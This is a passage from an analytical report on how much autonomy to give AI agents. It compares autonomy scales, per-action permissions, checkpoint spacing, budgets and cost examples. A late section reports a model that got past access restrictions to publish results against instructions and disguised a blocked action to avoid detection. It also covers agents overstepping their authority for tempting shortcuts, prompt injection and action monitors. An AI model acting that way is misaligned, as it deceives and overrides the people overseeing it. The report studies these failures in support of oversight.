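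In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems in proportion to their risk, autonomy and context of use, but it has no numbered levels. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the duties the European Commission proposed to postpone, and the amendments are now in force. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for Annex I, which covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

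None of the three invented jobs appears to be on the Annex III list. Screening job applicants is on it, and anyone deploying an agent to do that would have trouble justifying level 5 on the scale by Feng and colleagues, where people can only switch the agent off.

### What the scales take into account

The last four columns of the table show whether each scale uses the factor to choose a level.

| Scale | What defines a level | Who assigns it | Verifiability | Measured task length | Reversibility | Stakes |
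|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | The developer, perhaps with an outside certificate | No | No, but the proposed evaluation uses a success threshold | Not directly | As general advice |
| Zheng and colleagues | How people control the work, and its scope | Reviewers in the deploying organisation | In the example cases only | No | Yes | Yes |
| IMDA | When a person must approve | The deploying organisation | Not a listed risk factor | No, but the number of steps counts | Yes | Yes |
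| Reavis | When a person must approve, and how broad the limits are | The deploying organisation, with senior approval for high levels | Only as a safeguard for code | No | Yes, through the type of action | Yes, through the type of action |
| Gartner, in IT-Online | Whether the agent can act, and whether it needs approval | The deploying organisation | No | No | Only as a safeguard at the top level | Not directly |

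None of the scales uses a measured time horizon. Zheng and colleagues deliberately left out benchmarks because a definition that depends on them could soon be out of date. That is a good reason to keep measurements out of the definitions, but an organisation can still use them to choose a level. The required reliability can supply the number missing from the ExxonMobil flowchart. Suppose tests show that an agent gets 70% of library upgrades right. That is below the 81% needed without a check but well above the 41% needed with one. On cost alone, the company could allow upgrades at A3, with an engineer checking the result, but not at A4.

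Neglecting verifiability is more serious, because most of the middle levels rely on a person who can recognise a mistake. In the invented market report example, the reviewer catches only half of the errors. Requiring approval would make the report look well supervised, but half of the bad reports would still reach the managers. Dayos came closest to addressing this by asking whether a person could realistically review each step, though a reviewer with plenty of time may still be unable to judge a forecast.

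### One coding agent on five scales

Suppose an agent plans the library upgrade, edits a copy of the program and runs the tests, all without asking permission. It contacts the engineer only if it is stuck, and the engineer must approve the finished change before it becomes part of the program. The company could instead make the same agent ask before every command.

| Scale | Engineer approves the finished change | Engineer approves every command |
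|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (1–5) | 4 | Unclear |
| Zheng and colleagues (A1–A5) | A3 | A3 |
| IMDA (four levels) | Third | First |
| Reavis (0–5) | 3 | 1 |
| Gartner, in IT-Online (1–4) | 4 | 3 |

An agent that asks before every command is at the bottom of IMDA's scale and second from the top of Gartner's. IMDA's lowest level includes agents that act with approval, while Gartner has two lower levels for agents that can't act at all. Zheng and colleagues assign A3 both when a person approves the agent's actions and when a person can reverse them, so their scale doesn't distinguish between this engineer's two options.

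The unclear entry has a different cause. The user approves each action, as at Feng and colleagues' level 1, but the agent makes the plan, which at level 1 is the user's job. Even the 4 is debatable, because the arrangement begins to look like level 3 if the engineer sends the change back with comments. Feng and colleagues placed GitHub's coding agent at level 3 and a competitor, Devin, at level 4, based on what the companies had released by June 2025.

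The names of autonomy levels can mislead as much as their numbers. "Observe" is Gartner's lowest level, where the agent observes, while "observer" is the highest level for Feng and colleagues, where the user observes. Two companies that write "level 3" into a contract may mean very different things by it, so the contract should describe what the agent may do without someone's approval.

A lower autonomy level isn't always safer. Approval of every command ranks below approval of the finished change on three of the scales, but it may protect less well once the engineer starts approving prompts out of habit. It protects better when a single command can do lasting damage, because the engineer would see the finished change only after the damage was done. Having the agent work on a copy of the program removes most of that danger, but none of the scales would reflect this in its number.

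### Can one number describe an agent?

A single autonomy level may hide too much, since two agents at the same level can differ in other ways. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats autonomy as only one of five dimensions on which systems can be more or less like agents. The others are how the system interacts with its environment, how it learns and adapts, how it pursues goals and how well it stays consistent over time. A deployer doesn't need to set a level for each of these, because they describe the system more than its permissions.

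Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out intentions, including the tools to do so. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has high agency and little autonomy. IMDA makes a similar distinction with two examples of coding agents. One can search and read any file without asking but can't change anything. The other can browse the web and change files but needs approval at each step. The first has more autonomy but could do much less damage.

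The costs of the three invented jobs illustrate the same problem. Suppose the same agent did all three unchecked and got 95% of each right. Compared with paying a person, the company would save an average of $280 on each upgrade and $560 on each market report but lose 10 cents on each refund. These results differ only because the jobs have different costs, since the autonomy level and success rate are the same.

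The best reply to this objection is that five levels with memorable names are easier to use than a profile with a dozen scores. Zheng and colleagues point out that lawyers and risk managers take part in these reviews alongside engineers, and that people apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. Both of their scales have five levels for this reason, though they say other organisations may need more or fewer.

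But simplicity helps only if each level describes one thing, and some of the A levels describe two. They also rise in scope, from a single task at A1 to a whole organisation at A5. An agent that pays small refunds without approval has a narrow scope, which suggests A1, but the lack of approval and the difficulty of recovering the payments suggest A4. It could qualify for A3 if the company treats a spending cap as a sufficient safeguard, so two careful reviewers could easily disagree about its level.

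Reavis proposes keeping the autonomy level and combining it with the type of action in a grid. For example, financial transactions might need individual approval at level 1, a limit on batch size at level 2, and limits on amounts and recipients at level 3. He also asks whether one system should have several levels, so that it acts freely on some things and needs approval for others. A single number is still a convenient way to record when a person must approve, provided that nobody uses it as a risk score. The same record should include the agent's access, the stakes and the quality of the check.

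### Should any agent reach the top level?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They are most concerned about safety. Their position goes further than asking companies to deploy such agents carefully, because it would stop developers from building them.

Reavis says level 5 isn't suitable for enterprises, because the means of controlling such a system don't exist yet. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of their level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, since small errors can build up over many steps with nobody to correct them. But they say it might be justified when the material is so complex that a user who intervenes would make the result worse, or when the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its actions can't affect anything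 outside.

Neither is a convincing reason to remove every way of intervening. If users tend to make results worse, the organisation can limit who may step in and when, and still let someone correct the agent. The closed environment is a better argument, but only if the environment really is closed. Even then, a way to pause the agent and send it a correction is easy to provide and could save a long run that has started badly.

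Risk may not always rise as people give up control, since that depends on what the control was achieving. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the automated classifier stopped far more of them than people did, so replacing the human approvals with the classifier would have prevented more harm. However, the experiment covered only one kind of approval and one kind of error. A person may also notice that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, which a classifier looking for dangerous commands could miss.

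Much of the disagreement comes from what "the top level" means. Reavis defines it as an AI that sets its own goals, and Feng and colleagues define it as one that its user can't redirect. At A5, the agent makes decisions within policies that people have authorised, and the organisation remains accountable for those decisions. IMDA's top level requires only that nobody approves the agent's work as it goes along, and Gartner's still includes limits and a review of exceptions. An agent that pays refunds of up to $30 on its own, with a daily spending cap and a weekly audit, could be at the top of both IMDA's and Gartner's scales. But it wouldn't set its own goals, and a manager could change its instructions or stop it at any time.

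A company can therefore accept much of the case against full autonomy and still let agents work unsupervised. It could refuse to deploy agents that set their own goals or that nobody can correct, and decide separately for each job whether a person must approve the work.

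## Setting limits on a run and revising them

An autonomy level describes roughly when a person gets involved. The software that runs the agent needs more exact rules, such as which actions to block, when to pause and how much the agent may spend.

### Permissions for each type of action

An agent that clears phishing emails out of staff mailboxes can safely read every message, but one wrong deletion could destroy a legitimate message for good. Lenny Zeltser uses this example in a summary for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, to argue that deployers should set autonomy separately for each kind of action. His Security Autonomy Matrix (2026) distinguishes five kinds:

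- **Read.** A wrong query changes nothing but may expose data.
- **Write.** Someone can usually reverse a wrong change, at a cost, once they notice it.
- **Send.** Nobody can take back a message.
- **Spend.** An agent can use up a budget before anyone looks.
- **Delete.** A wrong deletion may be permanent.

Each kind of action gets one of five levels. At Manual, a person does everything. At Advisory, the agent recommends an action and a person takes it. At Supervised, the agent acts once a person approves the action. At Conditional, the agent acts alone within set limits and passes exceptions to a person. At Independent, a person only audits the agent's work afterwards. The phishing agent could be Independent for reading and Supervised for deleting, which wouldn't be possible with a single level for the whole agent.

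The matrix has one row for each workflow in which a mistake could be costly or hard to reverse. A row for the phishing agent might look like this:

| Decision | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Read: Independent. Move to quarantine: Conditional. Delete: Supervised |
| Accountable person | A named security manager |
| Gate | The manager approves permanent deletions and can restore anything in quarantine |
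| Remaining risk | An urgent legitimate message sits in quarantine for some hours |
| Review | After two wrong removals in a quarter, after a model change, and in any case on a set expiry date |

If nobody renews the row by its expiry date, every level above Supervised drops to Supervised, so the agent can't keep a higher level just because everyone forgot about it.

Zeltser would let an agent act alone if someone can undo a mistake before the damage spreads. Quarantine passes this test and permanent deletion doesn't, so switching from deletion to quarantine can justify more autonomy even if the agent hasn't improved. Requiring approval doesn't make an action easier to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action and how hard or expensive it is to roll back, regardless of who authorised it. For example, a company can make refunds easier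 to correct by holding each one for a day before paying it, but not by having a manager sign off on immediate payment.

Permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. An agent that may read customer records and send email, for example, could leak the records. Willison worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or document it reads. An agent that reads such material should therefore need approval for any action that could be seriously harmful, or at least have limits on where it can send data. Claude Code's classifier, for example, checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, because the same upload can be routine to one destination and a leak to another.

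### Where to stop a run

The best points to stop a run are just before an irreversible action and just after a stage that someone can check. The deployer can often rearrange the work to need fewer stops. If an agent drafts twenty customer emails before sending any, a person can review them together instead of stopping the run twenty times. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) observes that many long plans contain only a few safety-critical segments, such as payments or deletions, and that checking only those might be practical. The survey lists this as an open research problem because software must first recognise which segments are critical.

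Stopping after checkable stages saves work. Suppose a job takes a person eight hours and the agent's 50% horizon is also eight hours, with a constant hazard rate. If the agent does the whole job in one run, it succeeds half the time. If the job is split into four parts that would each take a person two hours, the agent succeeds at each part with probability 0.5^(1/4), or 84%.

Suppose also that a check finds every failure and the agent repeats whatever failed. If the agent runs the job as a whole, it needs two attempts on average (1/0.5), which is 16 hours of work measured in human time. Each two-hour part needs an average of 1.19 attempts (1/0.84), so the four parts together need 4.76 attempts, or 9.5 hours, which is 41% less work.

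| | One eight-hour run | Four two-hour parts |
|---|---|---|
| Success with no repeats | 50% | 50% |
| Success if the agent may repeat each run or part once | 75% | 90% |
| Average work until everything passes a perfect check | 16 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Jobs with an uncaught error, if each check catches 90% of failures | 9% | 7% |
| Jobs with an uncaught error, if each check catches 50% of failures | 33% | 30% |

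Splitting a job into four parts does not by itself make it more likely to succeed. If each part succeeds 84% of the time, all four succeed about 50% of the time (0.84⁴), the same as the undivided job. All of the gain comes from catching a failure early and repeating only the part that failed. Splitting without checking can also do harm. In the pilot study for *VReAct* (2026), a proposed design for agents with built-in checks, adding a planning stage that divided up the work without adding its check made the system markedly worse.

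Splitting a job keeps most of its saving in work when the checks are imperfect, but it hardly reduces the share of wrong results, as the last two rows show. Those rows also assume that a check on a part is as good as a check on the finished job. The check on a part may well be worse, since nobody can run an end-to-end test on a quarter of a program. If the checks on the parts catch half of the failures and a check on the finished job would catch 90%, the deployer needs the final check as well.

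The calculation also assumes that each repeat is independent of earlier attempts, which is doubtful because repeated runs of the same task mostly have the same outcome in METR's data. If the agent cannot do one of the four parts, it can repeat that part forever without succeeding. The check at least exposes the problem after two hours of work on that part instead of at the end of the job.

The assumption of a constant hazard rate matters much less. If each part behaves like a new two-hour task, the four parts take far less than 16 hours whether the hazard falls during a run (10.8 hours on a Weibull curve with k = 0.6) or rises (8.4 hours with k = 2).

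The calculations so far have treated checks as free. In the invented library upgrade, the agent costs $5 for each hour the work would take a person, a person costs $100 an hour and each check costs $50. If the agent repeats failed work until it passes, one long run costs $180 on average and four parts cost $285, because a failed eight-hour run wastes $40, which is less than the price of one check. If a person instead redoes whatever fails the first time, one long run costs $490 on average and four parts cost $367. Frequent stopping points are therefore worth paying for when checks are cheap, as automatic tests are, or when failed work is expensive to redo.

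*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the best distance between checks. If a failure means repeating everything since the last check, it is approximately:

best interval = √(cost of a check × average time between errors)

The classical formula for saving a computer's progress has an extra factor of two under the root because it assumes that a failure loses only half an interval on average. For the agent with the eight-hour horizon, the average time between errors is 8 ÷ ln 2, or 11.5 hours. If a check costs as much as half an hour of agent work, the deployer should check about every 2.4 hours. If it costs as much as one minute, the interval is about 26 minutes. The $50 check costs as much as ten hours of agent work and gives an interval of nearly 11 hours, which is longer than the job, so one check at the end is enough. The formula applies only if part of a check's cost is fixed. If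 the cost depended only on the amount of work to check, checking after every step would be best.

When people do the checking, the saving can be smaller. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use commercial agents. Seven were dissatisfied with seeing the work only at the end. Six said they could take over the agent's screen at any time but were still unsure when to look. The researchers then built a model that chooses stopping points to minimise total time, and tested it with 48 people who monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. Intermediate stops cut the time per task by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them to a single check at the end. The saving is probably smaller than the 41% in the example partly because people need time to check the work, find the error and correct it.

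Checks can be spaced unevenly. *Sherlock* (2025), a system for work that passes through several language-model steps, checks only the steps most likely to go wrong. It starts the next steps while a check is still running and returns to the last verified output if a result fails. This made jobs up to 48.7% faster than waiting for each check. Starting early is unsuitable for a step like a payment, because returning to an earlier output doesn't bring the money back.

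### Budgets and reasons to ask

A budget limits the damage when the assumptions behind a plan are wrong. In the example with four parts, an agent whose failures are independent finishes 99.6% of jobs within eight attempts, which cost $80 before checks. A job still unfinished at that cap is therefore probably one the agent can't do, and should go to a person. An agent with an 84% success rate fails the same part three times in a row only 0.4% of the time, so a third consecutive failure is a good reason to stop.

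Claude Code has a similar rule for blocked actions. If its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking for manual approval. There are some actions the user cannot approve, such as letting Claude send secrets to an outside destination. The classifier always blocks this, so a user who wants to do it has to run the command personally or switch to another mode.

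A time budget should be set in the agent's running time. The company has to measure this, because time horizons are based on how long tasks take humans. The budget should also be separate from any limit on what the agent may spend through its tools, because a refund agent that costs ten cents to run can still pay out thousands of dollars.

Besides budgets, a run needs rules for when the agent must ask. Anthropic examined half a million turns of Claude Code and found that the agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a request (13%) and to seek approval before an action (11%). These shares don't measure how often the agent should have asked and didn't, but they suggest that the agent can sensibly be left to raise questions about what the user wants, while software outside the agent enforces the stop before a payment or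 deletion.

### How much autonomy people grant in practice

Anthropic's February 2026 study is the largest published study of the limits people set on agents. It combines complete sessions from Claude Code, a single product used mainly for programming, with a sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on Claude. The tool calls cover many more kinds of work, but each shows only one action rather than a whole job.

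The median length of a stretch of work in Claude Code hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then declined somewhat. Experienced users relied on fully automatic approval about twice as often as new users and also interrupted the agent more often. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the difference in automatic approval may only reflect experienced users having had more time to change the setting.

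In the customer data, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a person. A person seemed to be involved in 67% of calls for complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the figures are best treated as upper limits.

The 0.8% figure for calls that looked irreversible is a share of all single actions, nearly half of which were in software engineering. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a job with 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. These actions are surely concentrated in certain jobs, so a deployer should count them in its own logs.

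Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Comparing agents' running time with METR's horizons can't establish this, because the horizons measure how long tasks take humans. Another argument is that the longest stretches of agent work grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were learning to trust abilities that already existed. But gradual uptake of each new model could also have smoothed out the jumps. The trend also covers only the longest one in a thousand stretches and doesn't show whether the work was right.

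Anthropic's internal data are more persuasive. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But if the models improved over those months, that would explain both changes, and the data wouldn't show that the earlier models could have worked well with less supervision. A better test would give the same agent similar jobs at two levels of supervision and compare the results.

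Later data suggest the claim is less general. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it, and one prompt led to about ten actions. Among users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task, between 28% and 33% of sessions ended in verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests. More than 90% at least partly succeeded. The true success rate probably lies between these figures, because many good results leave no such evidence. Supervising less is difficult because most sessions contain no proof that the job was done.

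By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without a permission prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. These users may have removed checks they still need.

An organisation can give agents a lot of autonomy and still monitor them, as Anthropic does. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, as Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and a monitor screened every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. Another system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reached a person. The low rate of blocks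 could mean that the agents rarely attempted anything harmful or that the monitor missed a lot. Planting known violations and counting how many the monitor catches would help determine which.

### When an able agent exceeds its authority

A deployer could measure verifiability and reliable task length well, choose a cautious autonomy level, and still have an agent that exceeds that level. A success rate measures how often the agent reaches its goal, but not what it does when following a rule would prevent it from reaching that goal.

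OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models tended to give up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one case, it was told to share its results only inside the company, but participants in the public project it was working on were asked to publish theirs. After about an hour, it got past the restrictions on outside access and published its results. In another case, a safeguard blocked its attempt to obtain other systems' private solutions, so it disguised what it was doing to avoid detection.

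OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not revealed this behaviour. They were designed for models that worked for shorter periods, and a model that gives up early has little opportunity to break a rule. Approving or blocking actions one at a time was also not enough, because each action could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small number of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks, though a few weeks of limited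 use is a short trial for behaviour that its earlier tests had missed. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour in September and promised to publish such reports regularly.

An agent can also overstep without meeting any block, because more access looks useful. For *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) wrote 648 scenarios with no attacker. An agent could complete each one within its authority, but each also offered a tempting shortcut outside it. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but could also search a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

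Across 13 models, the ones that completed more tasks also overstepped their authority more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of the tasks but overstepped in 57% of runs, and it finished only 40% of the tasks without overstepping. Ministral-3-14B, a much smaller model, completed about 83%, overstepped in 24% of runs and finished 63% of the tasks without overstepping. A company that chose between them by success rate alone would pick the one that overstepped more often. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the largest Qwen model overstepped slightly less than the smallest. Some of the models that overstepped least also did little. Llama-4-Maverick overstepped in 3% of runs and completed 27% of the tasks.

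These rates are much higher than a company should expect in ordinary work. The researchers ran each scenario eight times with two of the same 13 models, and an automatic filter kept it only if at least two of those runs involved a shortcut. Some of the limits were also unwritten professional norms. Human auditors judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of the 20 scenarios they checked. But in 86% of the scenarios analysed, at least one run completed the task properly, so most of the overstepping was avoidable.

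*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), another benchmark, also counts a run as safe only if the agent finishes the task and stays within its authority. In a subset that the researchers ran three times, about 76% of single runs met that standard. A company can score its own tests the same way, counting an unauthorised action as a failure even if the customer received the right refund.

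Most of the overstepping in the study by Cao and colleagues was agents reading more data than the task required. Telling an agent not to read the manager's mailbox may help, but giving it an account with no access to the mailbox is more dependable. Where the agent needs broad access, the monitor should look at the whole run. Violations should also be handled differently from ordinary mistakes. A wrong refund adds to the error rate, but an agent that disguises a blocked action may not follow the rules under which that rate was measured. One such case is enough to end the run and suspend the permission until someone understands what happened.

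### Raising, lowering and retesting a level

An organisation should base any decision to raise an agent's level of autonomy on a threshold it set beforehand. The software company GitLab advises choosing a success rate and a number of cases before giving an agent more freedom, and tracking how often the agent hands work back to a person. For the refund agent, the threshold could be no more than 15 mistakes in 500 carefully scored requests. At the invented prices, that result would support letting the agent work unchecked.

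GitLab also suggests tracking how often people accept the agent's output. This acceptance rate is a poor substitute for a success rate, because people who approve nearly everything out of habit will give almost any agent an excellent record. The decision to give an agent more autonomy should be based on a random sample of cases that someone has reviewed carefully.

*The Digital Apprentice*, a 2026 framework, tracks an agent's autonomy separately for each skill. A skill moves up only with evidence of competence and a recorded decision by a person, but it moves down automatically as soon as quality declines. This difference makes sense because restricting an agent without good reason leads to some unnecessary reviews, while giving it autonomy too early can let it do damage before anyone notices.

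An agent shouldn't keep gaining autonomy indefinitely just because it succeeds. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) accepts gradual promotion below a fixed ceiling but objects to promotion without one. An agent's record from its own work can support a decision about its reliability, but a claim about security needs outside evidence, such as an independent audit. A thousand correct $20 refunds are no evidence of how the agent would respond to a forged request for $50,000. GitLab advises that reviewers should eventually have to justify *not* widening autonomy, which is reasonable below a fixed ceiling but risky if there isn't one.

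Triggers for lowering an agent's level of autonomy should depend on how much work the agent does. Suppose the phishing agent removes 1,000 messages a quarter and the company accepts one wrong removal in a thousand. An agent that exactly meets this standard will make two or more mistakes in 26% of quarters, so a trigger of two wrong removals has a 71% chance of going off at least once a year. If the agent removes only 100 messages a quarter, two mistakes are an error rate of 2%, and the trigger is well justified. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, instead uses the failure rate over a period of time. If the rate for one category of incident exceeds the threshold, the agent loses autonomy for that category only. The design also calls for a review when people repeatedly override the agent.

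A new model needs a new test even if it is better on average. It may handle late deliveries more accurately but misjudge damaged goods, or it may persist where the old model would have stopped and asked. Zeltser's matrix reopens the decision after a significant model change because the agent earned its autonomy under the previous model. The agent can work at Supervised until the results are in. Testing is cheap for refunds, at $550 for 500 requests at the invented prices. Replaying old cases is also a useful quick check. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording the evidence behind coding agents' work, automatically lowers an agent's level if it does worse on replayed tasks, for example after a model upgrade. A company can do this only if it knows that the model has changed, so it should record the version with every run and, where the supplier allows it, keep using a fixed version until the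 new one has passed.

Besides the model, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists the prompt, tools, settings, stored memory, learned skills and subordinate agents as parts that can change. An agent that adds to its own memory can change a little every day without anyone installing an update. Retesting after each such change is impractical, so the company needs to test a small sample regularly or limit what the agent may store.

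An agent's authority can also become inappropriate even if the agent stays the same. The company may change its refund policy, connect the agent's database to a new system or double the workload of the person who reviews its exceptions. Somebody usually announces a new model, but these changes can go unnoticed for months. The expiry date in the matrix ensures that someone eventually checks for them.

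## Putting the limits together for three jobs

A company can decide whether to delegate a job by comparing the job's length with the longest task the agent completes at the reliability the job requires. The table makes this comparison for the invented agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. In each row, the required reliability comes from the cost formula, and the three curves convert it to a task length.

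| Job | Required reliability | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library upgrade (4 hours), no check | 81% | 4.9 hours | 2.2 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Library upgrade, with check | 41% | 21 hours | 24 hours | 25 hours |
| Customer refund (5 minutes), no check | 95.2% | 68 minutes | 12 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Customer refund, with check | 88.3% | 2.9 hours | 55 minutes | 76 minutes |
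| Market report (16 hours), no review | 92.2% | 1.9 hours | 27 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Market report, with review | 93.0% | 1.7 hours | 23 minutes | 38 minutes |

Delegating a job costs less than having a person do it wherever the length in the table exceeds the job's own length. The 24 hours in the second row apply to a longer upgrade only if the cost of a person, the cost of the agent, the cost of checking and the possible loss all grow in proportion to the upgrade's length.

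### The library upgrade

Without a check, the decision depends on which curve is right. If the hazard is constant, the agent gets 84% of four-hour upgrades right, and an upgrade costs $338 on average, compared with $400 for an engineer. On the other two curves, it gets about 75% right, and an upgrade costs more than $500. Researchers haven't settled which curve fits best, so delegating without the check could cost more than using an engineer. With the check, an upgrade costs between $159 and $216, which is less than an engineer costs whichever curve is right.

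Reliable task length is the main limit on this job, and the check loosens it. The company still has to allow for its engineers' familiarity with the code, which could make the upgrade count as a task of 20 to 72 hours on METR's scale. The agent would succeed 42% to 46% of the time at 20 hours, which is barely enough, and at most 23% of the time at 72 hours. The company can find out whether familiarity matters that much only by testing the agent on its own upgrades.

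A suitable test is to have the agent redo 20 past upgrades and require at least 13 correct results. An agent that gets 41% of upgrades right would have less than a 3% chance of passing, while one that gets 75% right would have about a 90% chance. At $70 for each run and check, the test would cost $1,400, which the company would recover within eight upgrades.

Under Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix, the agent can be Independent while it works on a copy of the program, but Supervised when merging the change. The engineer therefore checks the work once, after the tests have run and before the merge. Checking earlier isn't worthwhile, because each check costs as much as ten hours of the agent's work.

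### The customer refund

If the 16-hour horizon applies to refunds, a five-minute refund is short enough to delegate without checks. The agent would get 0.4% to 2.9% of requests wrong, depending on the curve, which is below the 4.8% the company can accept. But the horizon comes from software tasks, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Unchecked delegation isn't worthwhile if the agent's horizon for refunds is below about 7 hours on the Weibull curve, 3.5 hours on the log-logistic curve or 1.2 hours with constant hazard.

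Whether the agent should do refunds at all could depend on how it reaches the payment system. If it has to click through screens, and its horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter for such work, it gets only 63% to 87% of refunds right. That falls short of 88.3%, so a person should do the refunds even if someone could review every one the agent did. Epoch AI, a research organisation, cited an example from 2025 in which agents scored a little over 40% and people about 73% on simple computer tasks that took people a median of about 112 seconds. Those agents are old, but the example shows that a short task isn't necessarily easy.

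If the agent can use direct commands instead, the main concern is the number of requests. At 10,000 a month, it would make 36 to 291 mistakes, which would lose $1,800 to $14,600. Even with the larger loss, the agent would be cheaper than people, who would cost $25,000. If the riskiest 10% of requests contain 60% of the errors, reviewing them saves more than it costs once the agent gets more than 0.44% of all requests wrong. The error rate is above that threshold on two of the curves and close to it on the third.

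The binding limit is how much authority the company will give the agent over money it may not recover. The agent can handle payments at the Conditional level, where it pays alone within a cap and passes flagged requests to a person before any money moves. Holding unflagged payments for a day would give the company time to catch some mistakes.

The test should use 500 past requests and the same commands or screens as the real work, and allow no more than 15 mistakes. The AI critic Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that published horizons lack evidence at the 95% level, which this test would supply.

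### The market report

The agent completes 16-hour tasks half the time on every curve, because 16 hours is its 50% horizon. At that rate, a report from the agent costs $10,040 on average without a review and $6,240 with one, while a report from an analyst costs $1,600. Even if the review caught every error, the agent's report would cost $1,640 on average, because the review costs $800 and an analyst would have to redo half of the reports.

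A longer horizon could solve the cost problem in principle. Unreviewed reports would require a horizon of 137 hours with constant hazard, 351 hours on the log-logistic curve or 570 hours on the Weibull curve. But the company could not practically confirm that its agent had reached a 92% success rate, since that would take at least 37 reports and months of waiting for each outcome. The length of the task and the difficulty of verifying the report each rule out delegating it, and the verification problem is harder to fix.

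The agent should therefore be Advisory for the report as a whole, with an analyst choosing the trends and making the forecast. It can still do the parts that someone can check, such as collecting the figures. Suppose this takes 6 of the 16 hours and costs $600 by hand or $15 with the agent, that comparing the figures with their sources costs $60 and catches 90% of errors, and that an uncaught error costs $5,000. The required reliability is then about 50%, and the agent reaches 68% to 77% on six-hour tasks. Using the agent for this part would cost $313 to $407 on average, saving about $200 to $290 per report.

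The natural stopping point for the agent is after the figures are complete, before the analyst draws conclusions from them. The company can test the agent on figures from old reports, since the company can look up their sources. A few shadow evaluations, in which an analyst works on the same question as the agent, could reveal bad judgement in the rest of the job, but they couldn't show that the agent is 92% reliable.

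### Changing one input at a time

In the next table, the loss, the check or the horizon changes and the other figures stay the same. The improved check misses half as many errors for the same price, so it catches 95% of errors in the upgrade, 90% in the refund and 75% in the report.

| Job | Original decision | Loss ten times larger | Check misses half as many errors | 50% horizon of 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
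| Library upgrade | Agent, with a check | Person | No change | No change |
| Customer refund | Agent, with flagged requests reviewed | Person for flagged requests; agent with full review for the rest | No change | No change |
| Market report | Person, with help from the agent | No change | No change | No change |

Only the larger loss changes any decision. At $20,000, the checked upgrade needs 86% reliability, which the agent doesn't reach on any curve. The original decision holds for losses up to about $9,000 on the Weibull curve and $17,000 with constant hazard. Huang and colleagues find that such abrupt switches generally occur when checking costs money. Near the threshold, a wrong choice does little harm by the company's own accounting, because the two options cost nearly the same.

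Suppose a wrong refund costs $500. A person handling the requests costs $2.50 per request. If the agent handles every request and all its work is reviewed, the cost is $1.47 with constant hazard, but $2.60 or $4.07 on the other two curves. If people take the flagged requests and review the agent's work on the rest, the average cost is $1.39, $1.84 or $2.43. This split is the safest choice when the curve is unknown because it costs less than a person on all three curves, although it saves only seven cents on the Weibull curve. The agent's payments would then be Supervised.

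A simpler model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also switches toward full review as the harm grows. Write a for the share of actions that the agent takes without review, c for the cost of reviewing one action, h for the expected harm from an unreviewed action and r for how strongly errors spread through later unreviewed actions. Then:

cost per action = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + r × a)

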